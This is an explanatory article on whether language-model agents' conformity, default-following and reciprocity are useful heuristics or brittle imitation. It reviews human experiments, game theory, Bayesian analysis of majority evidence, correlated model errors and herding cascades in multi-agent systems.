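# Conformity, default-following and reciprocity in language-model agents: useful heuristics or brittle imitation?

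## Social heuristics, ecological rationality and how language models are tested

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. It becomes an agent when it makes choices or takes actions, alone or among other models or people. Researchers who test these agents with experiments from psychology and economics repeatedly find habits that people also have. Agents conform, giving up their own answer for the one a group endorses. They keep defaults, the options that take effect unless the chooser changes them. They also reciprocate, answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. One school of psychology holds that in people these habits are simple rules that work because they fit their surroundings. It is still disputed whether the same is true of models or whether they only imitate the behavior.

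Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested conformity in six small models, using mostly multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone. The experimenters then inserted six lines of the form "Person 1: The answer is X", where X was the wrong option to which the model had given the highest probability, and asked again. The models switched to a wrong answer on 57.4% of the questions they had first got right, a share called the harmful revision rate. The rate was 10.3% when the experimenters only asked the models to double-check, and 66.5% when the six lines were not attributed to anyone, so "conformity" at this stage describes the pattern without explaining it.

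The default case comes from a game about a shared resource. Four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens, and the more the group takes, the less each token is worth. The group does best if everyone takes 11 or 12. Players who each pursue only their own gain take about 18, and the resource collapses if each takes more than 23. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, added a line that filled in 26 for the model, followed by "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." The game gives no reason to choose 26, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 kept it with probability 0.98, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, given the same wording, kept it with probability 0.01.

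Evidence on reciprocity comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), in which 25 models played repeated games, including social dilemmas. In a social dilemma, each player gains by not cooperating, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if none do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in either case (2.1% and 1.0%). Affonso ran the largest models only once against each opponent in each game, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the gap between these two models is too large to depend on them.

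### Gigerenzer's account

The idea that simple rules can be good rules goes back to Herbert Simon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted to replace economic theory's perfectly informed, perfectly calculating chooser with one that has only the information and computing power of real organisms. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer built on this, and his *Moral Satisficing* (2010) defines a heuristic as a mental process that ignores part of the available information and does not compute an optimum. This definition does not cover whether the process gives good results, which only observation can settle.

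Gigerenzer uses the term "ecological rationality" for that separate question of which environments make a given heuristic more successful than another strategy, by some chosen measure. A rule is ecologically rational when it succeeds because it fits the environment in which someone uses it, so nobody can determine this by examining the rule alone. Simon compared this to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the capacities of the actor as the other.

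Gigerenzer argues that a heuristic can be more accurate than a more complex method while also taking less effort. This is a stronger claim than the usual textbook view, in which heuristics give up a little accuracy to save a lot of effort. In his main example, Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method that computes the best way to divide savings among investments, but split his own retirement money equally. In the studies Gigerenzer cites, the equal split beat the computed one on several financial measures, even though the computation used ten years of stock data.

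The expected squared error of an estimate is the sum of its squared bias, its variance and irreducible noise. Equal division has high bias because it ignores everything known about the investments, but it has no variance because it estimates nothing. Markowitz's method does worse because it has to estimate many quantities from a limited sample, and the resulting errors outweigh the bias of equal division. With 50 investments, it would need about 500 years of data to outperform equal division.

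The claim therefore holds only under a condition that experiments on models can easily fail to meet. Gigerenzer grants that calculation works better than heuristics in what the statistician Jimmy Savage called a small world, where the chooser knows every option, consequence and probability. He counts most experimental games as small worlds. The case for a heuristic is weakest when a prompt gives the full table of payoffs, which is close to a small world even though the other players' choices remain unknown.

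Gigerenzer offers four social heuristics as a starting point:

- *Imitate-your-peers*: do what the majority of your peers do.
- *Equality*: divide a resource equally.
- *Tit-for-tat*: be kind first, then copy the partner's last move.
- *The default heuristic*: if there is a default, do nothing about it.

No social heuristic is good or bad in itself. Imitation can lead a person to give to charity or to discriminate against a minority. Parents who divide their attention equally each day will give two children the same total over the years, but with three, the middle child gets less than the others because he or she is never the only child at home. A person who plays tit-for-tat will be kind for life to one spouse and nasty to another, depending on how each spouse behaves.

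In Gigerenzer's account, these rules mainly help people coordinate. Imitating the majority almost guarantees acceptance by one's peers, and keeping to legal defaults makes a society more uniform. This benefit does not obviously carry over to a model, which gains nothing from being liked by "Person 1" when it answers a science question. If going along with the other answers helps the model at all, the most plausible reason is that those answers contain useful information.

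The theory is also descriptive. Gigerenzer aims to explain how people behave and to use that explanation to advise them on how to reach goals they already have. He says he is not telling anyone what their moral goals should be. He does make one normative claim, that maximising cannot serve as the general standard for decisions in an uncertain world. But his account does not imply that a person or a model ought to conform because conforming is a heuristic.

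### What people do

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated a student among six to eight others and had everyone say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were in on the experiment, and on 12 of 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People who match such lines alone err less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects went along with the majority in 36.8% of these judgments, though about a quarter of them never did. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities added little. One truthful ally cut errors by three quarters. Even a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority brought them down to 9%, so much of the reduction came from breaking the unanimity. In interviews, some who yielded said they had decided that they were wrong and the group right, while others had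 not wanted to spoil the results. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, replicated the effect among students in Bern, finding 33% errors, and 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 strict replications with an average error rate of 25%.

Defaults move people at least as strongly. Gigerenzer reports that about 12% of people were potential organ donors in Germany, where donors have to sign up, compared with 99.9% in Austria, where everyone is a donor unless they opt out. In an online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, Americans imagined that they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their donor status. More than 80% ended up as donors when that was the default and about half as many when it was not, although changing the answer took no effort. Montero-Porras and colleagues report that people playing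 the resource game described above took 14.4 tokens on average with no default and 19.8 in the first round when the experimenters had filled in 23 as the default. The effect faded in later rounds, once the default was gone.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard test of reciprocity. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, and their choices determine how many points each scores. The points below are the usual ones, which Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) also gave to their models in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*.

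| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. The argument for defection is hard to refute in a single game. It also holds when the players know how many rounds they will play, because neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

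Cooperation can be the better choice when the game is repeated and its end is uncertain. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, beat far more elaborate programs. Its success depends on *w*, the chance that another round follows. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which is 3/(1 − *w*). Constant defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), so cooperation earns more only if *w* is above 1/2. A player who alternates, defecting first, earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, and cooperation beats that only if *w* is above 2/3. When another round is less likely than these thresholds require, cooperating is a mistake. Noise (random errors that flip a move) also hurts tit-for-tat, because one error can set two such players retaliating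 against each other.

### How a model becomes an experimental subject

A model handles text as tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word. In the first stage of training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in an enormous amount of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given the opening of a story about two prisoners, it produces more of the story.

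Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on demonstrations of good answers, human judgments about which of two answers is better, or rewards for results that a program can check. The models in the three opening cases had all been post-trained. A habit in such a model may come from the base model's training text, from post-training or from both. One way to find out is to compare a base model with its post-trained version. This is easiest with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

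In these experiments, all the information a model has about its situation is in the prompt, the text it receives before it answers. No memory carries over from one round of a game to the next. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) therefore described the payoffs in sentences, added the history of moves and scores, and asked for a choice, then sent the whole text again with the latest round added for each new move. They named the options F and J so that words like "defect" would not influence the choice. The "majority" in a conformity experiment is usually also just a few lines of text written by an experimenter.

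Researchers can let a model write its answer and count the results over many runs, as Affonso did, or they can read the answer probabilities directly. For a multiple-choice question, Hu and Qu took the probabilities of the option letters at the answer position and rescaled them to add up to 1, once before the inserted lines and once after. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, the probability of 26 is the probability of "2" multiplied by the probability of "6" given "2". Default pull is the probability of 26 when it is the default minus its probability when there is no default. This method detects shifts too small to change the final answer. It works only where the developer reveals the probabilities, which is why Montero-Porras and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini.

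They also switched off the GPT models' reasoning, so their results may not hold for the same models when they reason before answering. Many agents now write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so this reasoning can change the choice. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) measured the probability of defecting after every sentence of a model's reasoning. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, this probability rose sharply once the model had settled on the right type of opponent.

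### Pattern and sensitivity

A model that yields to a false majority a third of the time matches the rate among Asch's students, but the students' behaviour also depended on circumstances, and a single ally was enough to stop most of them from yielding. Conformity, default-following and reciprocity are useful when they adjust to circumstances in this way. A majority deserves more weight if its members judged independently, a default deserves more if somebody competent chose it, and a defection may deserve forgiveness if it was a mistake. The question is therefore whether a model that shows the human pattern also shows the sensitivity to circumstances that makes the pattern useful to people. People are an imperfect standard for this sensitivity, since some of Asch's subjects still yielded when the lines differed by seven inches. It is also unsettled whether a model's environment should be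 taken to be the text it learned from or the task it is given.

An overall rate of conformity cannot show whether conformity is a useful heuristic or brittle imitation. As *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) points out, a model that never yields to its peers rejects their right answers along with their wrong ones, so experiments have to measure how it responds to both. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), Qu, Fu and Hu compared unanimous peers with peers who disagreed among themselves. Unanimous wrong peers raised the rate at which models changed right answers to wrong ones from 15.6% to 62.9%, while unanimous correct peers raised the share of wrong answers put right only from 32.7% to 51.5%. This gap is not clean evidence that models are easier to mislead than to correct, because the questions a model first gets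 wrong tend to be harder.

An older result suggests the opposite. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again with a player who had defected once, even if that player cooperated in every later round. When they added to the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in the third round. A player who understood that a defection can be a mistake would do the same, but so would a model that follows whatever the prompt hints at. Telling these two apart takes experiments in which the prompt hints at a choice other than the sensible one.

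## Four accounts of why models conform, follow defaults and reciprocate

GPT-4 returned to cooperating once the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and there are at least four possible explanations. The model may have learned a rule that works, since human writing contains many cases in which people did well by forgiving an accident. It may have reproduced what people do in such cases, whether or not forgiving helps in this game. The extra sentence may have made the forgiving answer a more likely continuation of the text. Or the model may have worked out that some defections were accidents and that punishing them would lose points. The same explanations could apply when models follow majorities or accept defaults. Few researchers defend any of them as a complete theory. Most have studied one of these habits, or a related one, and commented briefly on its cause.

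### Useful rules

Nobody appears to have argued in print that a language model's conformity is ecologically rational, but work on other questions contains the parts of such an argument. The argument would be roughly as follows. People's simple rules succeed in the situations people usually meet. Text records the rules together with those situations, so a model that learns to predict the text learns the rules and something about when each applies. The rules therefore work for the model too when its tasks resemble those situations.

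Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, come closest to the conclusion. They gave OpenAI's models puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, including questions with a false assumption, such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?" One GPT-3 model accepted the assumption in 72% of cases, although it answered correctly when asked about the facts directly. GPT-4 caught 88% of the errors. They then ask whether catching such errors is always better. People in conversation take turns quickly, and a partner who checked every word would keep interrupting, so a model that overlooks a small slip may be doing what fluent conversation requires. But they also point out that models do harm by repeating falsehoods, and they leave the question open.

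Their remark is about conversation, but it also applies to conformity. They call their puzzles a "hostile" environment, built to mislead. A prompt is hostile in the same way when it shows six speakers agreeing on an answer that the experimenter picked because it is wrong. In ordinary life, six people who independently give the same answer to a science question are usually right.

The idea that language itself carries heuristics comes from a study of GPT-3.5. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to play a collector who has owned a rare coin for two years, has just found an identical one and must give one of them to a museum. It kept the older coin in 37 of 40 runs, as did 34 of 40 people. Psychologists usually explain this preference by ownership and a dislike of losses. Suri and colleagues argue that a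 language model cannot dislike losses, so patterns in language may be enough to produce the effect in a model, and perhaps part of it in people. They also allow that language may only trigger other processes in people, or that models may form abstract concepts of their own. The test is weak evidence that the model inherited a rule, because the prompt asked for a collector's choice, which a good predictor of text should get right. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that "LLMs internalise social heuristics" from human language. The models it tested penalised unfairness and weighed losses more heavily than gains, though less strongly than people do.

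An inherited rule has to suit the tasks a model faces. This is more likely if text preserves the structure of human environments. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) offer evidence that it does. They had a language model invent about 10,000 classification tasks, such as telling healthy food from unhealthy by its sodium, fat and protein. As in a standard collection of real datasets, a few features carried most of the information, features were often correlated, and a simple linear rule usually separated the classes. In such an environment, a rule can ignore some information and lose little accuracy. A separate network they trained on these tasks predicted people's choices in psychology experiments better than several established theories. But none of the tasks involved a majority, a default or another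 player, and a model that can describe an environment does not necessarily follow the rules that suit that environment.

In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) told nine models to act as a clinician choosing between two diagnoses. Each model saw a symptom that indicated the correct diagnosis two times in three, and the opinions of one to three colleagues who were each right just as often. When the combined evidence made one diagnosis 67% likely, the models that chose it reported an average confidence of 66%. At 80% they reported 77%, and at 89% they reported 86%. In a legal version, where each piece of information was right only 55% of the time, the models gave colleagues' opinions about twice the weight of their own equally reliable information. They used the majority as evidence in both versions, but gave it too much weight when the evidence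 was weak.

Copying others when unsure would be a sensible rule, and *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports a pattern that fits it. Each of twelve models tended to conform most on the hardest tasks, with difficulty measured by how the other eleven performed. This is not decisive evidence that models follow the rule, because a weakly held answer should be easier to change with any text, social or not.

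Following the majority plainly works in one setting, where agents must settle on a common choice and no information favours any option. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), agents running some of the most capable models reached agreement this way in groups larger than people usually manage. Gigerenzer's point that imitation helps people coordinate applies here too, even if the agents don't care about acceptance.

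Defenders of ecological rationality also explain failures. As *CogBias* (2026) summarises their view, biases appear when someone applies a heuristic outside the domain it is adapted to. This explanation could excuse any result unless they state in advance what the model's environment is and which cues should switch the heuristic on or off.

### Imitation

A model could also learn what people do without learning when it works. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) give the general argument for this view in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They distinguish truth-seeking processes from processes that transmit what others already hold. Perception and scientific theorising are truth-seeking because they make predictions about the world and are revised when those predictions fail. Transmission aims at a faithful copy, whether or not the copied content is accurate.

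Children copy every step of a complex action they have watched, including steps that contribute nothing to the result, which psychologists call overimitation. But they also leave out actions that look like mistakes and copy the ones that look intended. According to Yiu and colleagues, nothing in a language model's training serves to find out what is true. They see these models as a cultural technology, like print or a library, that passes on what people have written.

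Yiu and colleagues do not discuss conformity, defaults or reciprocity, but their argument extends easily to conformity. People who follow majorities have usually learned from experience whose agreement means something. The text a model learns from may show people following majorities but leave out most of that experience. The model would then follow a majority in the situations where people in the text do, without checking whether that majority knows anything.

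Their own experiments concern tools. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is associated with a compass, but the teapot is the useful object because it has a round bottom. Over a set of such problems, children aged three to seven picked the useful object 85% of the time. GPT-4 was not far behind at 76%, while text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, scored only 9%. These scores are from 2023 and are no guide to what current models can do.

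The argument about training also fits current models less well. Yiu and colleagues grant that reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the results, comes closer to seeking truth. Developers now train many models with rewards for answers that a program can check. This penalizes answers for being false, which next-token prediction does not do. Yiu and colleagues suggest, however, that training on human judgments may itself be a form of cultural transmission, since people decide which outputs to reward.

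Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) argue for the imitation account in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, people had chosen 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, which shows a preference for Tenits. In the other, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone indifferent to the currency would. The models then chose between a sure sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of either with equal probability. They favoured the currency people had chosen about as strongly in the second version as in the first, even though the second gave no evidence that people preferred that currency. The prompt encouraged this by presenting the choices as examples of how people treat the two currencies differently. The study had no human participants for comparison, so it is hard to know whether people would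 have been more careful.

In a further test, the prompt described an experiment on people's willingness to accept gambles. GPT-4o and Qwen copied the reported choices as readily when the experiment had 43 participants as when it had 10,583, which Yechiam and Tarabeih take as a sign of shallow copying. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the prompt reported that 40% of people accepted one of the gambles in one condition and 80% in the other, and samples of 43 are large enough to establish that gap.

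The same paper also contains evidence against pure imitation, because the models copied people's preference less often when doing so reduced their expected winnings. When copying cost nothing in the informative version of the currency test, 37.5% of runs took the sure sum only if it came in the currency people preferred. When copying cost half the expected winnings, 17.0% still did.

Irrelevant cues can also make a speaker more influential. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, found that models conformed more to a speaker who had been given an attribute of an influential speaker. They warn that even shirt colour could come to signal influence in this way. People also follow marks of status, but shirt colour has no bearing on whether a speaker is right.

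### Response to wording

Text that asserts an answer can make that answer more likely to come next, so models might show these behaviors without following any social rule. The six lines in a conformity prompt would make the option letter they assert more likely, and a pre-selected 26 would do the same for the digits 2 and 6.

This account may also explain reciprocity, though less obviously, because the prompt in a repeated game contains a record of past moves. If the moves are labelled with letters, a model that just repeated the other player's last letter would play tit-for-tat after the first round without any notion of returning a favour. Researchers could test for this by giving the two players different letters for the same move, so that repeating the letter would no longer repeat the move.

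No author defends this account for all three habits. Hu and Qu, who found that repeated wrong answers sway models even when attributed to no one, use "conformity" only to describe what models do. Their working hypothesis is that models treat repeated assertions as if they were independent pieces of evidence, which goes beyond simply being pulled along by the text. Montero-Porras and colleagues come close to the account for defaults, concluding that the prompt's framing governs whether models keep them.

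Suri and colleagues used an anchoring test to see how far a number in the text can move ChatGPT's answer. They asked it to think of a random number, judge whether a bartender in Memphis owned more or fewer books than that, and then estimate how many he owned. The average estimate was 21 books when the random number had to be between 10 and 20, and 106 when it had to be between 100 and 200. An anchor like this resembles a default, but nobody recommends the number and it does not take effect if the chooser does nothing. If arbitrary anchors moved a model as much as defaults do, we would have little reason to think the model follows a rule about defaults. But people are also swayed by irrelevant numbers, averaging 22.5 and 80.5 on the same task, so finding this effect in a model does not rule out imitation.

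A model's response to wording can even look like competence. If seven people take seven hours to tailor seven jackets, four people also take seven hours to tailor four. Hagendorff and colleagues found that two small GPT-3 models solved some puzzles of this type but failed nearly all the others. The answer to these puzzles is the number that appears most often in the question, and the models tended to repeat that number whatever the puzzle. Correct behaviour in one setting therefore does not show that a model follows a sensible rule.

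### Reasoning about incentives and opponents

A model may conform or reciprocate because it has worked out that doing so serves the goal in the prompt. Payne and Alloui-Cros hold this view of repeated games, partly because of the reasons models gave for their moves in tournaments. Such reasons are uncertain evidence. Zhong and colleagues point out that when GPT-4 explains its conformity as "Bayesian reasoning", the phrase may come from scientific texts in the training data and have little to do with why the model conformed. It is better evidence if a model follows the payoffs when imitation and the prompt's wording would lead it to choose differently.

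Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, found choices of this kind in a one-round game called Snowdrift. Both players receive $3 if at least one of them cooperates. Cooperating alone costs $1.50, and two cooperators split that cost. Let *x* be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating earns 2.25*x* + 1.5(1 − *x*) on average, or 1.5 + 0.75*x*, while defecting earns 3*x*. Cooperating therefore earns more on average only when *x* is below two thirds.

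The prompt called the moves "action 1" and "action 2" and stated what percentage of the wider community believed that action 1, the cooperative one, was good. Klingborg and colleagues ran three open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters (Qwen 3.8, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer) 1,000 times at each percentage. Cooperation collapsed once community support reached roughly 67%. A player trying to earn the most money would do the same if they treated community support as the probability that the other player would cooperate. A model that favoured the option most people endorse would have cooperated more as support grew.

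The models' actions did not fully match payoff-maximising play. All three models departed from it at 100% support, and Qwen and Gemma no longer followed it in any simple way when they also had to state publicly which action others should take. Their stated beliefs moved towards the community's view even where their actions moved away from it, so a model can endorse the community's view while still choosing its actions by their payoff.

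When the prompt added that the user cared about money, consistency between beliefs and actions, and agreeing with the community, the pattern reversed and cooperation generally rose with community support. Klingborg and colleagues read this as a shift towards human-like decisions. A simpler reading is that the models took account of a goal the user had just stated, so their conformity came from following instructions.

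These models also reasoned before they answered, which favours this account from the start. Written reasoning can change answers considerably. When Hagendorff and colleagues told text-davinci-003 to use algebra, the share of its answers to mathematical puzzles that were tempting but wrong fell from 80% to 29%. Right answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because the model often reasoned badly. But GPT-4 still solved 88% of the puzzles when told to give the shortest possible answer without explanation. Hagendorff and colleagues compare this to a well-developed intuition that comes from meeting similar problems before. A choice that fits the incentives may therefore come from a learned rule without any deliberation.

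### How the accounts combine

The accounts partly concern different questions, because imitation is about how a model acquired a habit and usefulness is about how well the habit fits the task. A newcomer who copies how the locals queue learns a rule that works, without needing to know why it works. Likewise, a model could have learned to trust majorities by copying people, and the habit could still be useful wherever majorities tend to be right. The two accounts conflict only over whether the model also learned when to use the rule. Even that difference is smaller under the theory of appropriateness, which holds that people also act largely by completing patterns they have learned from others.

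A response to wording can be useful in the same way. If claims repeated in a text are more often true than other claims, giving weight to repetition is a crude heuristic that fails when an experimenter repeats a falsehood. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, describe a similar rule among AI agents that left notes for one another on a public wiki. An agent chose an option with a probability close to that option's share of what it could see. They say copying is the strategy that takes the least effort there, since a note is useful only if the next agent finds it and understands it. Copying also makes the agents easy to steer, because whoever writes first sets the convention for the rest.

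Reasoning can operate alongside the other mechanisms and limit their effects. The currency test fits a model that copies people by default but copies less as the price rises. The three habits may also have different explanations. The same model might treat a majority as evidence, keep a default because the number is already in the text, and reciprocate because it has worked out the value of future rounds.

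### What each account predicts

Few researchers stated predictions for all three habits, so most of the predictions below are inferred from the logic of the accounts. The horizon of a repeated game is the number of rounds left, or the chance of another one. The useful-rules and reasoning accounts make the same predictions in much of the table, since a good heuristic and a good calculation often lead to the same choice. They differ most when a familiar problem appears in an unfamiliar story, because a learned rule may then fail to apply, while a calculation from the payoffs should give the same answer.

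Knowing when in training a habit appears only partly separates the accounts. A habit already present in a base model cannot have come from post-training, but useful rules, imitation or wording could each still explain it. A habit that appears only after post-training could reflect either new reasoning skill or what human judges rewarded.

| Test | Useful rules | Imitation | Response to wording | Deliberate reasoning |
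|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidential value of a majority** | Follows more when members are competent and independent, or when its own answer is uncertain | Follows when people in text typically would, even if the majority is uninformative | Follows the asserted answer, with or without speakers | Weighs the stated evidence, and goes against the majority if that pays |
| **What a default conveys** | Keeps it more often if someone competent chose it | Keeps it where people usually do, with little regard to who chose it | Keeps any pre-filled value, even a random one | Keeps it only if it serves the goal or helps predict others |
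| **Noise and horizon in repeated games** | Adjusts roughly, in familiar kinds of situation | Repeats a familiar pattern such as tit-for-tat, with little adjustment | Moves wherever the prompt hints, whatever the payoffs | Forgives likely errors, and defects when future rounds are too unlikely |
| **Stability under rewording** | Stable unless the new wording suggests a different kind of situation | Changes with the story and the role | Changes even with trivial edits | Stable while payoffs and information stay the same |
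| **Stage of training** | Base model, including the sensitivity to conditions | Base model, with human feedback possibly strengthening it | Base model | Mainly after post-training, and most clearly when the model reasons first |

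## How much a majority's opinion is worth as evidence

A model that follows majorities for the information they carry should follow some and resist others. Under Bayes' rule, it should multiply its odds of one answer against another by how probable the majority's opinion would be if the first answer were true, divided by how probable that opinion would be if the second were true.

Suppose a question has *m* options and a source is right with probability *p*. If B is the correct answer, the source names B with probability *p*. If another option is correct, the source errs with probability 1 − *p*. As long as its errors spread evenly over the *m* − 1 wrong options, it then names B with probability (1 − *p*)/(*m* − 1). Hearing this source answer "B" should therefore multiply the odds of B against any other option by

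*p*(*m* − 1)/(1 − *p*).

A question has four options that are equally likely at the start. A model that is right 90% of the time answers A, which gives A a factor of 0.9 × 3/0.1 = 27. Three peers, each right 60% of the time, answer B, and each contributes a factor of 0.6 × 3/0.4 = 4.5. If the peers err independently, their factors multiply to about 91. The options A, B, C and D then have weights of 27, 91, 1 and 1, so B is correct with probability 91/120, or about 76%, and the model should switch to B even though it is far more accurate than any of its peers.

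If the three peers are copies that always agree, the second and third add no evidence. Only one factor of 4.5 then counts toward B, so its probability is about 13% and yielding is a mistake. The prompt could look the same whether the peers are copies or independent.

| Who answers B | Factor for B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent peers, 60% accurate | 20 | 55% | 41% |
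| Three independent peers, 60% accurate | 91 | 22% | 76% |
| Three copies, 60% accurate | 4.5 | 81% | 13% |
| Three peers, 60% accurate, who copy each other on one question in ten | 16 | 59% | 36% |
| Six independent peers, 40% accurate | 64 | 29% | 69% |

If the peers copy one another on even one question in ten, keeping A is again the right choice, because three independent peers would so rarely agree on the same wrong answer that, when they do, copying is the more likely explanation. Peers who are usually wrong still provide evidence, as long as they are right more often than the 25% they would get by guessing.

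The evidence needed to justify a switch also depends on the model's confidence on the particular question. If the model gives A 97% and each other option 1%, the odds for A over B are 97 to 1, which the three independent peers no longer outweigh. If it gives A only 50% and the others equal shares of the rest, the odds are 3 to 1, and a single peer is enough to make B the best answer. Hu and Qu's speakers asserted the wrong option the model rated most likely, so less evidence would justify a switch.

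In the example, a model that always yields to three independent peers is right 76% of the time and does better than one that never yields. But an experiment that uses only wrong majorities tests only the cases where this policy fails, and would record a harmful revision rate of 100%. The rate by itself therefore can't establish that a model is irrational when it is high or has good judgment when it is low, since a model that never changes its answer would also have a low rate.

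It is better to test whether models' yielding varies with the peers' accuracy, number and independence, and with the model's own confidence. Prompts need to state these conditions for the results to be clear, and many don't. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), going from five peers to ten often made little difference, and in many cases models chose the peers' answer more often with five. This would be a serious error if the peers were independent, but about right if the model assumed they were copies of one another.

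### Peers that share their errors

When an agent's peers are other language models, their errors are usually not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 97% for two related Llama models and 99.87% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so a majority made up of more accurate models is not automatically better evidence.

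*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If the 15 models had made independent errors, a majority vote would have scored at least 95% even with each model right only 70% of the time. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair, since identifying the best model requires knowing the answers.

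Shared errors can make agreement much weaker evidence, even if no model sees another's answer. Suppose that in the four-option example, 87% of each peer's errors fall on B when A is correct. Each peer then names B with probability 0.6 if B is correct and 0.35 if A is correct. The factor for B over A drops from 4.5 to 1.7 for each peer, and from 91 to about 5 for all three together.

Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found that they gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. The sample is too small to show how common this is. Agreement across companies is still evidence of correctness whenever models agree on the right answer more often than on the same wrong one, so the paper's warning that such agreement is not itself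 evidence is too strong as a general rule.

### Information cascades

Peers who start with independent evidence can lose their independence by answering in turn, which economists call an information cascade. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) builds on the standard model of these cascades. People decide one after another whether to buy a car that is either good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right with probability *q*, and sees what the earlier people chose but not their signals. Let *b* be the probability that the car is good, given those choices. A rational buyer acts on the private signal only while *b* lies between 1 − *q* and *q*. Outside that range, the earlier choices outweigh any single signal, so the buyer follows them regardless of their own. Their choice then reveals nothing about their signal, so *b* stays the same and everyone after them ignores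 their own signal too.

If signals are right 70% of the time and the starting odds are even, two people are enough to start a cascade. If the first two buy, *b* rises to 84%, and the third buys even after a bad signal. If the first two disagree, *b* returns to 50% and the process starts again. The group eventually settles on the wrong choice with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%, regardless of its size. If 100 people voted on their private signals alone, the majority would almost never be wrong. Nobody in the cascade has reasoned badly, but 100 identical choices may contain only two signals' worth of evidence, so an observer who counts them as 100 separate signals would greatly overestimate the evidence.

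Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, looked for this kind of feedback in 13 models. They adapted the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose among unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. Each agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one population of 1,440 agents worked without information about the others. Sixteen other populations of 720 agents each saw running totals of recommendations, and eight of these saw the most recommended songs listed first.

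The totals moved models much further from their independent choices than download counts had moved people. The average shift, by a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, was about nine times the human one with lists in random order and four times with sorted lists. In all 13 models, when lists were sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent population did. GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as far. Models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less.

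The comparison with humans is rough, because people heard music and the models read lyrics. An agent that can read only four of 48 songs can also reasonably start with popular ones. Its error is that it doesn't discount totals that earlier totals have inflated. Because taste has no correct answer, the experiment measures dependence on others better than error.

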